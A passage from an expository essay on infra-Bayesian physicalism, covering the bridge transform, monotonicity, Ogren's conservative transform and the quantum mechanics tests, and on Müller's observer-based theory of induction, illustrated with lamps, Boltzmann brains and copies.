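The theory also uses distributions whose total is less than one, which it calls contributions. They arise when the reasoner discards possibilities that conflict with an assumption and doesn't rescale the rest. If 0 and 1 each have probability 0.5 and the reasoner discards 1, what remains is a weight of 0.5 on 0. A belief Θ is then a convex set of contributions that also contains its own limits and, for every member, all smaller contributions. To count as a hypothesis it must include at least one contribution with a total of exactly one. The expected value of a loss f is

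$$\Theta(f)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\sum_{z}\theta(z)\,f(z)$$

where θ is one contribution in the set and z runs over the possibilities. If f is 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, Θ(f) is the event's upper probability. Under complete uncertainty about P, both outputs have an upper probability of 1, so upper probabilities can add up to more than one.

### A joint belief about physics and programs

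In the theory, a "computational universe" is a complete assignment of outputs to programs, and Γ is the set of all computational universes. If P is the only program, Γ is {0, 1}. If there are ten programs that each print one bit, Γ has 1,024 elements. Only one element is correct, but the reasoner doesn't know which. Every element also assigns outputs to programs that never halt. Kosoy considers this harmless because no observation can contradict the output assigned to such a program.

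The second ingredient is a set Φ of physical states, where a state can be the whole history of a universe. Each hypothesis has its own Φ. One hypothesis might describe particles and another quantum fields or a cellular automaton. Kosoy and Appel assume that Γ and Φ are finite to keep the mathematics simple.

A hypothesis Θ is a belief about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x a physical state. Suppose a computer runs P and shows the result on a screen. The hypothesis can leave P's output completely uncertain and still give no weight to any pair in which the screen and the output disagree. This also gives a meaning to "if the digit were odd" when the digit is in fact even. The reasoner keeps only the contributions that give no weight to output 0, which would mean an even digit, and in all of these the screen shows 1.

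Filan asked how much work it takes to specify this dependence of physics on programs. Kosoy replied that the prior should include hypotheses with many different dependences, as well as some with none, and that evidence should narrow them down. Kosoy and Appel don't define such a prior, but Kosoy thinks one could adapt Solomonoff's construction by letting its programs consult an oracle, an outside source whose answers aren't assigned probabilities.

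A hypothesis has to contain more than the equations in a physics textbook, because those equations don't specify what would be different if a digit of pi were different. With this extra information, nobody has to label physical states with program states. A rock that would be the same whatever the digit was doesn't have to count as running P, however cleverly someone labels its states afterwards.

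### The bridge transform

The transform takes a belief about pairs (y, x) and produces a belief about triples (y, α, x), where α is the set of computational universes that the physical world does not rule out. If the screen shows 0, α is {0}, and the world realises P. If nothing in the world depends on P, α can be {0, 1}.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose a program prints the digit and a light shows only whether the digit is even. When the light is on, α is {0, 2, 4, 6, 8}, so the world realises the program in part. Or suppose a light shows only whether two one-bit programs have the same output. When they do, α is {00, 11}, which fixes that the outputs are equal but not what either output is.

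According to Kosoy, a universe runs a program when the counterfactuals for its different outputs look physically different. The formal definition turns this into two conditions. A contribution θ on triples belongs to the transformed belief Br(Θ) if and only if:

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y is in α. The correct outputs can't be among those the world has ruled out.
2. θ passes a replacement test for every function s from Γ to itself. Replace each y by s(y), leave α and x alone, delete the weight of any triple in which s(y) is not in α, and then forget α. The result must be a contribution in Θ.

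In symbols, the replacement test is

$$\mathrm{pr}\;\chi_{y\in\alpha}\;(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\;\in\;\Theta\qquad\text{for every }s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

The operations apply from right to left. The term with s changes the outputs and keeps everything else, then χ deletes the triples that now break the first condition, and pr drops α.

The test stops α from being too large. In the example of the computer with the screen, suppose a contribution gives weight to the triple with output 0, α = {0, 1} and a screen showing 0. Let s replace every output by 1. Since 1 is in α, the triple is kept and becomes the pair "output 1, screen shows 0". The hypothesis gives that pair no weight, so the contribution fails the test. With α = {0}, the same replacement deletes the triple, leaving nothing that could conflict with the hypothesis. So if α contains several outputs, the reasoner must be able to switch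 between them without contradicting its own beliefs about physics.

Kosoy and Appel admit that this reading isn't what led them to the definition, and that most of the support for the definition comes from its mathematical properties. For example, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* shows that forgetting α in Br(Θ) gives back exactly Θ. The transform therefore adds a belief about what the world runs without changing any belief the reasoner already had. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to a small quantum system, criticises the use of every function s as not fully principled, because an arbitrary function can scramble the outputs of many programs at once. The paper's results mostly need only that some s can turn any computational universe into any other, so they might still hold if the definition changed.

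### A lamp that partly depends on the digit

Suppose now that the physical world consists of one lamp. The hypothesis leaves P's output completely uncertain and gives the lamp these probabilities:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| If P prints 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| If P prints 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Overlap (the smaller of the two) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here it is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, and the distributions overlap on the remaining 0.5 of the probability.

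The weight of α = {0, 1} is split between the cases where the lamp is on and where it is off. When the lamp is on, replacing every output by 1 moves all of that weight to the pair "output 1, lamp on", where the hypothesis allows at most 0.3. Replacing every output by 0 gives a weaker limit of 0.8. When the lamp is off, the same two replacements give limits of 0.7 and 0.2. So α = {0, 1} can have a weight of at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

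The following contribution reaches this limit. Let P's output be 0. The contribution gives α = {0, 1} a weight of 0.3 with the lamp on and 0.2 with it off, and gives α = {0} the remaining 0.5 with the lamp on. Replacing every output by 0 leaves weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which the hypothesis allows for output 0. Replacing every output by 1 deletes the triples with α = {0} and leaves 0.3 and 0.2, within the 0.3 and 0.7 allowed for output 1. The other two functions on {0, 1}, the identity and the swap, give the same two results. The upper probability that the world doesn't realise P is therefore 0.5.

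A machine could produce the probabilities in the table by tossing a fair coin. On heads it runs P and turns the lamp on if the output is 0. On tails it ignores P and turns the lamp on with probability 0.6. The lamp is then on with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 if the output is 0 and 0.3 if it is 1. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* proves that any two distributions split in this way, and that the upper probability of "not realised" is one minus their total variation distance.

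More physical detail can reduce that number. If ten lamps depend on P in the same way and their noise is independent, the two distributions overlap by only about 0.08. A world with a thousand such lamps almost certainly runs P.

The transform bounds the probability that P is realised only from below. If α always contains just the correct output in some contribution, replacing that output with the other one leaves the empty contribution. Every belief contains the empty contribution, so the test never excludes this case. "P is realised" therefore has an upper probability of 1 under every hypothesis, even if the lamp has nothing to do with P. The quantum paper gives the intuition that a finer description of the same world might always reveal P running somewhere, so it studies the upper probability of "not realised" instead. An agent can become sure that a program runs but not that it doesn't,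 which has strange consequences for what the agent can want.

### Why one probability distribution is not enough

The transform needs Knightian uncertainty about P. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.6 whatever P prints. With complete uncertainty about the output, the two distributions overlap entirely, and the upper probability that the world doesn't run P is 1, which is sensible because the lamp has nothing to do with pi.

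A Bayesian hypothesis gives each output a probability of 0.5 instead. Any contribution in the transformed belief with a total weight of one must therefore put 0.5 on each output. If every output is replaced by 0, the weight already on output 0 stays there, and any weight on output 1 with α = {0, 1} is added to it. The hypothesis allows only 0.5 on output 0, so the added weight must be zero. The same argument with the outputs exchanged rules out weight on output 0 with α = {0, 1}. The world therefore runs P in every contribution with a total weight of one, although the lamp does not depend on P's output.

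Smaller contributions can still leave P unrealised, but only by discarding part of the total. If a program has N equally likely outputs, the weight on "nothing about the output is fixed" is at most 1/N, which is practically zero for a program with a long output. So on a Bayesian hypothesis, nearly every program counts as running. The same happens in the full theory whenever a hypothesis assigns certainty to an output. If the reasoner is sure that 2 + 2 is 4, replacing 4 with 5 always fails the test, so every world counts as running the sum.

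### Combining hypotheses with different physics

The order of steps also matters when the reasoner has several hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel give an example with one bit of computation and one bit of physics. A screen shows P's output on the first hypothesis and the opposite bit on the second. The screen depends on P either way, so the world runs P. But if the reasoner mixes the two hypotheses half and half before applying the transform, the screen shows 0 half the time whatever P prints, so the transform allows P to be unrealised with an upper probability of 1.

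The theory therefore transforms each hypothesis separately and mixes the results:

$$B=\sum_i \zeta_i\;\mathrm{pr}\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i)$$

Here ζ_i is the prior weight of hypothesis Θ_i, and pr now also has to drop the physical state, because particles in one hypothesis and fields in another have no common description. To add the beliefs, one takes a contribution from each, scales it by its prior weight and sums the results, for every possible choice of contributions. The combined belief B is only about y, the outputs of programs, and α, the facts about those outputs that the world fixes. Kosoy and Appel show that mixing the hypotheses first would give the same B if each physical state also included a label for the hypothesis it came from.

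### Finding yourself by your source code

The reasoner's source code, G, is a program that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. Γ must include a separate computation, G(h), for each history h. If the world realises G(h), then it contains the reasoner with history h.

In Kosoy's example, a reasoner wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. Given a red room as input, the reasoner's program decides whether to raise the left hand or the right. The reasoner compares the counterfactual in which the program answers "left" with the one in which it answers "right". If the physical world is certain to look different in the two cases, the hypothesis predicts a red room. The two cases can look the same in a world with no robot, or with a robot that never enters a red room. Some hypotheses predict both a red room and a green room, because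 their worlds run the program on both inputs.

The reasoner must know its own source code for this. Programmers can arrange that with quining, a technique by which a program constructs a copy of its own text.

The agent chooses a policy in advance, with an action for every history it might have, and never updates the weights ζ_i on evidence as Bayes' rule would. Suppose one hypothesis has the world running G on "red room" and another doesn't. On the second hypothesis, the policy's action for a red room has little or no effect on the loss, so the first hypothesis determines that action. In a red room, the agent therefore behaves much as if it had seen the room and rejected the second hypothesis. Similarly, a hypothesis on which the agent probably never exists has little influence on its actions. This effect replaces the likelihood that a prior over worlds lacks.

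### Comparing policies

The agent needs a loss function L, where lower is better. L can't refer to physical states, because each hypothesis has its own set of states, and translating fields or particles into something the agent cares about would take another bridge rule. So L depends on y and α. A selfish agent's loss depends on which inputs the world runs the agent's program on. An agent that wants paperclips cares about whether the world runs computations that simulate a physics with many paperclips in it.

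The loss of a policy ρ is

$$\text{loss}(\rho)=\max_{\theta\in B}\sum_{(y,\alpha)\in C_\rho}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha)$$

where C_ρ is the set of pairs (y, α) that are consistent with the agent following ρ. All other pairs drop out of the sum, and nothing rescales the rest.

A second reason for Knightian uncertainty is that a Bayesian agent's beliefs about its own policy distort how it compares its options. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and the agent is 99% sure that it will go left. The pairs in which it goes right have a total weight of 0.01, so going right has an expected loss of at most 0.01, however bad the results. If the agent were certain that it would go left, it would calculate a loss of zero for going right. With complete uncertainty about its own policy, each option can have full weight, so the agent can compare them fairly. The quantum paper describes this uncertainty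 as a representation of free will.

It remains to define C_ρ. The naive choice is to require that G gives the same action as ρ on every history. But then the agent has to answer for copies of itself that somebody starts up with invented memories. If such copies count, the agent can never rely on having seen what it remembers, and it can't learn anything from experience. Kosoy and Appel therefore impose the policy only on histories that meet two requirements:

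- The memories are continuous. At every earlier point in the history, the world fixes what G does there, and G does what the history records.
- The memories are truthful about computation. If the history includes a report from the agent's computer that P printed 1, then P's output in y really is 1.

Suppose a copy of the agent remembers entering a red room, raising its left hand and seeing a door open. The policy applies to its next action only if the world also ran G on the red room and G raised the left hand. If someone creates the copy with these memories and G never ran on the red room, the theory treats the copy's next action as an outside event. It does the same if G would have raised the right hand, since the agent then remembers something it wouldn't have done. Sleep and anaesthesia cause no problem, because the theory requires a continuous sequence of inputs, whatever happens to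 the body in between, and the memories on waking continue from the last ones before losing consciousness.

Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative. They support it with one result, that C_ρ depends only on what ρ does on histories that could arise while the agent follows ρ. The quantum paper's theorems hold for both the naive and the fair versions, so they don't help to choose between them.

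### Recovering the ordinary agent and environment

A theory that removes the boundary between agent and environment should still give the usual answers where that boundary exists. Suppose an agent goes through a left or right door, finds a red or green room, and then raises its left or right hand. The left door leads to a red room with probability 0.8 and the right door with probability 0.3. The agent's loss is 1 in a green room and 0 in a red room, so the ordinary expected loss is 0.2 for the left door and 0.7 for the right.

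In Kosoy and Appel's translation, Γ is the set of policies and Φ is the set of 8 complete histories. The agent acts at the start and after each of four combinations of door and room, so there are 2^5 = 32 policies. The hypothesis leaves the policy completely uncertain and, for each policy, assigns histories the environment's usual probabilities.

Suppose the history is "left door, red room, right hand". This history fixes the agent's action at two points and leaves the other three open, so α can contain up to 8 policies. The world has run the agent's program at the start and in the red room behind the left door. It need not have run the program on any history that didn't occur.

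Kosoy and Appel turn the ordinary loss into a function of y and α by giving each history the agent has experienced the loss of its worst possible continuation, then taking the lowest result. When the agent has lived through one complete history, this is the loss of that history. The left door therefore has an expected loss of 0.2 again and the right door 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove that the losses agree for every policy in every environment that responds only to the actions the agent actually takes, including environments with Knightian uncertainty.

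The result is a useful check on the definitions, since a mistake in the transform or the fair counterfactuals would probably have shown up. It doesn't test whether the definitions can do the harder task of finding an agent among quantum fields, because the physical states in the translation are already lists of the agent's actions and observations.

The two theories also agree for agents with a computer that runs other programs, provided those programs are independent of the agent's choices. Without this condition, the theories should disagree. According to Kosoy and Appel, an agent that simulates itself on its computer should expect to experience the simulation, whereas in the ordinary framework the simulation is just more data.

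They also differ when the environment contains a predictor. Suppose a predictor runs the agent's program on "you have gone through the right door" to decide what to put behind the left door, and the agent then goes left. The ordinary loss counts only what happens behind the left door. A selfish physicalist agent can also incur the loss from the simulated visit to the right door, because the predictor really did run its program on that input. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artefact and expect that agents with unselfish loss functions can avoid it.

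## What infra-Bayesian physicalism settles and what it leaves open

Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes bridge rules from the prior. In the towel example, a law that changes the fine-structure constant when one camera goes black must specify that camera in physical terms. Kosoy and Appel expect this to take about as many bits as the reasoner's source code. If the code is a million bits long, the amended hypothesis's prior probability falls by a factor of 2^1,000,000, compared with 2^30 under a prior over data streams.

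The simulators who imitate the reasoner's data also lose most of their advantage, because the true hypothesis no longer needs a long bridge rule that the simulators' hypotheses can shorten. Those hypotheses still get some weight, but Kosoy and Appel hope a reasoner could protect itself by acting only when its plausible hypotheses agree. Theories of the reasoner's origins now matter too, because a hypothesis has more influence on the reasoner's choices if it makes the reasoner's existence probable.

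A Solomonoff reasoner has trouble discovering physicalism because the hypothesis has to refer to the reasoner's source code. The same obstacle exists in reverse, so an intelligent physicalist assigns a low prior probability to a strict boundary between itself and the world.

### Copies, crowds and false memories

Kosoy told Filan that the number of identical copies of a reasoner is "not even a well-defined thing", for much the same reasons as in Bostrom's divided-wires example. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a world either runs the reasoner's program G on a given history or doesn't, perhaps with some probability, so SIA's infinite total and the presumptuous philosopher problem never arise. The theory avoids the counting problem but doesn't solve it, because it gives no odds of being one copy rather than another.

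Different histories do count separately, and some worlds run G on all of them. Suppose the agent gives such a world a weight of 0.99 and incurs zero loss there whatever it does. The remaining 0.01 goes to a lawful world where pressing a button reduces the loss from 1 to 0. Pressing it lowers the expected loss from 0.01 to 0, so the lawful world alone determines the choice. Kosoy and Appel note an exception for agents that care only about their own actions, not their observations, but consider such agents contrived.

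This deals with two rivals that the pointer approach had to exclude by pointer length. The string of all binary numbers would be the same whatever G returned, so it doesn't require G to run. The program that runs every program runs G on every history, so it hardly affects a selfish agent's choices.

The drawback is that a selfish agent also ignores serious cosmology. If eternal inflation makes everything happen somewhere, the agent needs no cutoff measure, but it acts as if eternal inflation were false, however good the evidence for it. This may be acceptable in a theory of choice, but it is less acceptable in a prior over worlds, which should give the probability that the cosmology is true.

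The fair counterfactuals exclude a lone Boltzmann brain, because G never ran on the earlier parts of its remembered history. But the definition only requires that the world ran G on each earlier part somewhere, and these runs don't need to be physically connected. A universe with e^(10^122) Boltzmann brains would contain brains at every earlier stage of your memories, so a brain with all of your memories could qualify. Such a universe would also run G on practically every history, so it would lose its influence anyway.

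### Whether the rock comes back

Labelling the states of Putnam's rock has no effect in this theory, but a hypothesis can itself include an odd link between physics and programs. For example, a rock runs G under a hypothesis that combines ordinary physics with the claim that a certain grain in the rock would have vibrated differently if G had raised the other hand in the red room.

Kosoy expects evidence to narrow down the possible links, and to some extent it can. If a hypothesis links n one-bit outputs to n grains at random, and the reasoner then calculates the outputs, they all match the grains with probability 2^-n. Someone could choose a link that fits, but specifying the choice would take about n bits, so it would gain nothing. However, no evidence bears on outputs that nobody calculates. Two hypotheses can also agree on everything that happens and differ only about what would have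 happened if G had acted differently, so the prior has to choose between them.

A simplicity prior does better here than a limit on the length of mappings, because a mapping could refer to the source code without the code counting toward its length. Under the simplicity prior, the odd link has to include G's code, which adds a million bits in the example. Ordinary physics doesn't need to include that code to produce a brain that runs G. A much shorter hypothesis links grain number k to program number k for every k, but then the rock runs G on every history and again has little influence.

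This defence depends on how the prior measures length. Kosoy and Appel suggest that measuring it relative to the agent's own source code might put physicalist and data-stream hypotheses on a roughly equal footing. With that measure, a link to G would add almost no length, and the rock would be a serious candidate again. A universal machine with G as a built-in command would have the same effect.

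*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls for a "theory of origin", an account of how the agent arises in the universe the hypothesis describes. One suggested test is to count the bits needed to describe the agent's source code given the physical hypothesis. If very few are needed, the hypothesis probably has the code written into it and is contrived. The paper doesn't turn this into a definition.

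The theory therefore moves the triviality problem into the prior, which Kosoy and Appel left undefined. Kosoy has since sketched a Solomonoff-like version. Its programs can query two oracles, one for the actual outputs of computations and one for an alternative set of outputs. A program may rule out the alternative only if it has asked both oracles the same question and received different answers. This makes it more precise what a world "knows" about a computation, but the weights still depend on the choice of universal machine.

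### Why no world can be worse than nothing

The original bridge transform can establish that a program runs, but not that it doesn't, because a more detailed description of the world might always show that it does. Since the agent plans for the worst case, an agent that wants a program not to run always plans as if it runs.

Kosoy illustrates the consequences with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room or a green room. Suppose the red room is pleasant and the green room is torture. The middle column of the table gives some natural losses, where lower is better. In each row, the agent acts on the highest loss among that row and all the rows in which the world runs everything in that row and more.

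| Experiences the world runs | Natural loss | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red room only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Green room only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent considers an empty world just as bad as one containing only the torture. It also doesn't mind adding the torture to a world that already has the red room. In general, running more computations can never make a world worse, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. It follows that the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and that creating another, disconnected world can never do net harm. A selfish agent must likewise rank its own death as the worst outcome.

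Kosoy and Appel found this odd and offered several explanations. They thought the most plausible was that humans, who can easily imagine a world worse than nothing, are not perfect physicalists. Another is that no agent can be sure that death is the end, so a small chance of an afterlife makes death better than the worst case. Neither is convincing, since a person can prefer an empty world to one containing only torture without being confused about physics. They also mentioned a simple fix, keeping only the contributions in which the fewest programs run, but they expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.

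### Ogren's conservative transform

Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) develops that way out, using mathematics by Kosoy. Recall that α is the set of computational universes that the physical world hasn't ruled out, so a larger α means that the world settles less about what programs print. The "conservative" bridge transform has four steps:

1. Apply the original transform.
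2. Keep only the contributions in which no weight could move to a larger α.
3. Apply every replacement function s to these contributions, delete the triples in which the new outputs are not in α, and add the results to the collection.
4. Add all mixtures, limits and smaller contributions.

Under the conservative transform, a program in effect doesn't run unless the hypothesis gives a reason why it must. For the lamp that is on with probability 0.6 whatever program P prints, the original transform gives "P runs" an upper probability of 1, and the conservative transform gives it zero. An agent can then be sure that a world contains no green room, so it can act on the natural losses in the table.

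Ogren proves that the new transform always produces a consistent hypothesis about which programs run, and that it can produce every such hypothesis. Mixtures of these hypotheses are also consistent. One consequence is that if program Q runs only when program P prints 0, then P has to run. This makes sense because anyone who could see whether Q was running could tell whether P had printed 0.

The change also gives a selfish agent more freedom when a world runs its program on several histories. The original theory counted only the best-off version of the agent. The agent can now care about an average or about the worst-off version, but somebody has to choose. This choice brings back part of the question of how to weigh different observers, now as a question about values rather than probabilities.

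The conservative transform loses refinement, the property that narrowing a hypothesis only narrows the conclusions about which computations run. Ogren gives a counterexample with a single physical state and two computational universes, 1 and 2. If the reasoner is completely uncertain which universe is correct, the transform allows only α = {1, 2}, which rules out neither universe. If the reasoner then becomes certain of universe 1, replacing 1 with 2 fails the test, and α has to be {1}. The narrower belief therefore leads to a conclusion that the broader one excluded. The original transform avoids this because the broader belief already allows α to be {1}.

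So a reasoner who doesn't know the answer to a sum can be certain that the world isn't computing it, and then become certain that it is, just by learning the answer. This seems a serious fault in an agent that wants to avoid particular computations, because its confidence that they aren't running may only reflect its ignorance of their results. Kosoy still thinks that an agent can't learn with confidence that a program is not running, and that this will limit any learning guarantees.

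Kosoy has sketched another way to escape monotonicity. The agent singles out one person and cares about that person's actions and observations, with no restriction on the losses. However, each hypothesis then needs a bridge rule to locate the person.

### Quantum mechanics as a test

In the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement makes the wave function collapse to one outcome, with probabilities given by the Born rule. The many-worlds interpretation has no collapse, so every outcome happens in some branch. In 2024, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* compared the predictions of infra-Bayesian physicalism with the Copenhagen ones for a small system without collapse, made up of an agent with a memory tape and a quantum environment.

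For each policy the agent might follow, the hypothesis assigns Born-rule probabilities to every possible measurement on the whole system, including the memory tape, but leaves the correlations between different measurements completely uncertain. The bridge transform gives the upper probability that the agent's program does not run on a given history. If the two theories agreed exactly, this upper probability would equal the Copenhagen probability that the history doesn't happen.

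The upper probability that a history is unrealised doesn't exactly match the Copenhagen probability that the agent doesn't see it. The counterexample uses one quantum bit with two equally likely results, and the agent chooses between two actions after seeing the result. The Copenhagen probability that the agent doesn't see a given result is 1/2. But some joint measurement on the bit and the memory has an outcome with probability 2/3 under the agent's actual policy and zero under both policies that respond differently to that result. The distributions therefore overlap by only 1/3, so the upper probability that the history is unrealised is at most 1/3.

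A similar calculation shows that both results can be realised at once, each with its own version of the agent. In 2022 Kosoy had told Filan to expect a single universe with one copy of everything, except in strange experiments on oneself. A measurement that treats the agent's memory as a quantum object is such an experiment, so the counterexample doesn't show that people ordinarily split.

The paper proves upper and lower bounds relating the two theories. The upper probability that a history is unrealised is close to 1 if the history is very unlikely under the Born rule, and close to 0 if it is very likely. In a later review, Kosoy concludes that only some branches exist, and that any statistical test an agent runs in an ordinary environment will eventually confirm the Copenhagen probabilities. A stranger result is that an early part of a history can be more likely to be realised than all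 its continuations together, as if some branches disappeared.

The two theories can assign different losses to the same policy, even over a long time, because one early result can determine everything that follows. But if the agent can always get from any situation to any other, the lowest average loss it can achieve becomes the same under both theories in the long run.

In the "Wigner's friend" thought experiment, a friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. The Copenhagen rules can give the two people conflicting predictions about Wigner's result. The paper considers a friend who wants to influence that result. Infra-Bayesian physicalism recommends the action that is best if the laboratory's quantum state never collapses, while a friend who believes in collapse would choose differently.

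These results are encouraging because nobody designed the bridge transform for quantum mechanics. But the model starts with a division between agent and environment and assumes that the environment depends on the agent's policy. It therefore doesn't test whether we can use the theory to find an agent in a universe described without one. Several of the proofs also use monotonicity, so someone needs to recheck them for the conservative transform.

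### Are realised computations objective?

Kosoy and Appel raise a doubt that affects the whole project. A reasoner who is sure that 2 + 2 is 4 will count every world as running the sum, but this certainty is a fact about the reasoner. Two reasoners could therefore agree completely about physics and still disagree about which computations a world runs, because one knows more mathematics.

Their tentative answer is that the reasoner is part of the world. Once it has learned a fact, its brain or memory contains that fact, so the world does settle it. A second reasoner who knows that the first is rational should agree. This works for facts that somebody in the world has learned, but not for a lifeless world, where the answer still depends on the mathematical knowledge of whoever holds the hypothesis.

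Kosoy hopes to prove a version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which shows that rational people with the same prior can't knowingly continue to disagree. Physicalists could share a prior, whereas reasoners with priors over their own data streams don't share one in the required sense, since each prior is about different data. Kosoy has renamed the theory "Formal Computational Realism" and says one can see it as a rejection of physicalism, because it gives physics no meaning unless combined with beliefs about computations.

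### Learning and the choice of transform

Kosoy and Appel argued that a prior without bridge rules should allow faster learning. To show this, they would need a regret bound, which limits how much worse an agent does than one that knew the truth from the start. They have described only simple cases. For example, if an agent can run an experiment that reveals which hypothesis is true without losing anything, it should do about as well as if it had always known. In 2025 Ogren still called the missing theory of learning the biggest hole.

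Kosoy's notes on learning propose a narrower goal. An agent can't safely learn physics by trial and error in every possible world, because some mistakes are irreversible. It can learn mathematics by running calculations. The notes describe an agent in three parts:

- A simulator runs any computation on request.
- A learner chooses the computations and uses the results to write a program.
- A controller runs that program and deals with the outside world.

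The agent's beliefs about physics stay fixed in its prior, and learning only helps it work out what they imply. That makes the undefined prior more important, since learning wouldn't correct a bad one. The proposal also has to leave out the side effects of running computations, which is awkward in a theory where agents care about which computations run. For example, a detailed simulation of a person in pain would count as a person in pain. The notes state a condition that a successful learner should meet, but don't prove that any algorithm meets it.

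Ogren would also like a list of natural properties that only one bridge transform satisfies, which could settle whether to use the original or the conservative version. But Kosoy and Appel saw a direct tension between refinement and the ability to establish that a program isn't running, so a list that required both might rule out every transform.

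## Proposals that give up a prior over objective worlds

Every construction so far starts with a world and then has to find an observer in it. Two proposals avoid this problem by giving up the prior over objective worlds. One assigns probabilities only to what an observer experiences next. The other keeps weights on worlds but treats them as a measure of how much an agent cares about each world.

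### Starting from the observer

The physicist Markus Müller, whose random walk failed to single out a natural universal machine, later proposed a theory with no fundamental world at all. Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, defines an observer state as a finite string of bits containing all of an observer's memories and present observations, conscious or not. The central postulate is that an observer in state x next gains a bit a with probability

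$$P_U(a\mid x)=\frac{M_U(xa)}{M_U(x0)+M_U(x1)}$$

where M_U is the Solomonoff prior on the universal machine U. The postulate mentions no laws of physics and no external time. Müller regards these probabilities as chances rather than beliefs. An insect at the edge of a table may have a high chance of falling next, even if it is too simple to believe anything.

UDASSA also applies the Solomonoff prior to observer-moments, but it gives each moment a weight, while Müller's postulate determines how likely one state is to follow another. Müller's theory counts every finite string as an observer state, so it needs no definition of an observer.

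### How a world appears

Müller first proves that regularities tend to persist. Suppose a program can check some property, and the property has held in every state so far and can always hold in the next one. Then the probabilities that it fails at each later step have a finite sum. For example, after n ones in a row, the probability of a zero is about 1/n or less for most n.

Simple regularities stabilize faster, because the upper bound on the total probability of exceptions is lower for a property with a shorter description. "Gruesome" regularities, such as a run of 1s that switches to 0s at step N, take longer.

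The next theorem covers laws that involve chance. Müller proves that, for any computable probability law μ, the observer's own chances converge to μ with probability at least 2^-K(μ). The proof combines the convergence of Solomonoff predictions with the minimum weight that the prior gives μ.

A short program for μ reads random bits, changes its working memory and occasionally prints the observer's next bit. The observer can't compute M_U, but can try to work out what is in the program's memory and use that to make predictions. Müller identifies the running of this program with what the observer calls the external world. That world follows simple laws, its outcomes involve chance, and it begins in a simple state that resembles a Big Bang.

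Müller doesn't know whether the chances converge to some computable law with probability one. The bound is also weak for a world like ours. If our laws take 16,000 bits to specify, as Hutter guesses, the bound guarantees them a probability of only 2^-16,000. It is far higher for a much shorter program that produces fair coin flips forever. The theory is therefore better at explaining why an orderly life stays orderly than why anyone has an orderly life in the first place.

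### Other people

The postulate does not require two observers to share a world. If Alice meets Bob, the laws of her world give probabilities for the next state of Bob's brain, and the postulate separately gives probabilities for what Bob will experience. Müller proves that the two sets converge as Bob's state grows, provided that Bob lives forever and never forgets anything.

Alice's probabilities for what Bob will experience can differ greatly from Bob's own if his state is much simpler than the laws of Alice's world together with his location in it. Müller calls Bob a "probabilistic zombie" in this case. For example, Alice may see Bob watching the sunrise when an observer in Bob's state would most likely experience something else.

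If a meteorite has a 99% chance of killing Bob, Alice should expect to see him die. But the postulate always gives Bob a next state, so he never experiences an end. Müller can't determine what Bob would experience instead, because the postulate only adds bits to a state and can't represent forgetting. Müller leaves a version with forgetting to future work.

Müller takes seriously the possibility that there is no shared world, partly because of quantum theory. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), a later and less technical account of the view, discusses a thought experiment by Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues. Two people in distant sealed laboratories each measure one particle of an entangled pair. An experimenter outside each laboratory then either asks the person inside for the result or measures the whole laboratory.

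If quantum theory applies to the laboratories, no joint probability distribution can cover all four people's results for every choice of measurement. The proof assumes that choices at one laboratory can't affect results at the other, and that the experimenters choose freely. This constrains priors over complete records of the world but doesn't rule them out. Bohmian mechanics allows distant influences, and in many-worlds quantum mechanics a result holds only within a branch.

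### Boltzmann brains and copies

Müller considers a universe with one ordinary Bob and 10^90 Boltzmann brains in exactly his state, x. Bob will next have a normal experience, z, while the brains will have a chaotic one, y. If every body in state x counts equally, y is about 10^90 times as likely as z.

On Müller's view, it makes no sense for Bob to ask which of these bodies he is, because he is the state that they share. He can only ask whether z or y will come next, and the number of bodies doesn't enter the formula. For y to be likely, a short program that follows Boltzmann brains would have to explain x well. There are two ways to write such a program:

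- It can search the universe for any random brain. This program is short, but it has almost no chance of producing x.
- It can search for x in particular. This program has to contain a description of x, so it is at least about K(x) bits long.

A program that follows one person on a planet can be much shorter than K(x) and still make x far more likely than a random search does. Müller concludes that Bob should expect z, and that the number of Boltzmann brains a cosmology predicts is no evidence against it. His argument is close to the one from short pointers and depends on the same unproved assumption, that ordinary observers have shorter descriptions than Boltzmann brains.

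The rule also applies to duplicates. Suppose technicians scan you, destroy your body and start several simulated copies with different futures. Assigning the copies equal probabilities would again fail if there were infinitely many. Müller's postulate gives each possible next state a probability that depends on your present state, however many copies the technicians make.

It follows that nobody is created or killed when a simulation is started or stopped. Müller argues that torturing someone in a simulation with no input from outside does no harm, because the simulated world exists as a mathematical object whether or not anyone runs it. Once programmers intervene or talk to the simulated person, the shortest explanation of that person's states includes the programmers, and their choices affect that person.

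Such a conclusion needs strong evidence, which is hard to get. In the updated version of the paper, *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), Müller accepts that nobody else can check what a scanned patient experiences. The simulated person will remember the hospital whether or not the patient has "really" woken up. Müller hopes that success with publicly testable predictions will support the private ones. But any good method of induction also predicts that familiar laws will keep holding, so this success hardly favours Müller's theory over its rivals. The revised version of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) calls the same approach an active research programme and retracts some earlier, stronger claims.

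### The machine again

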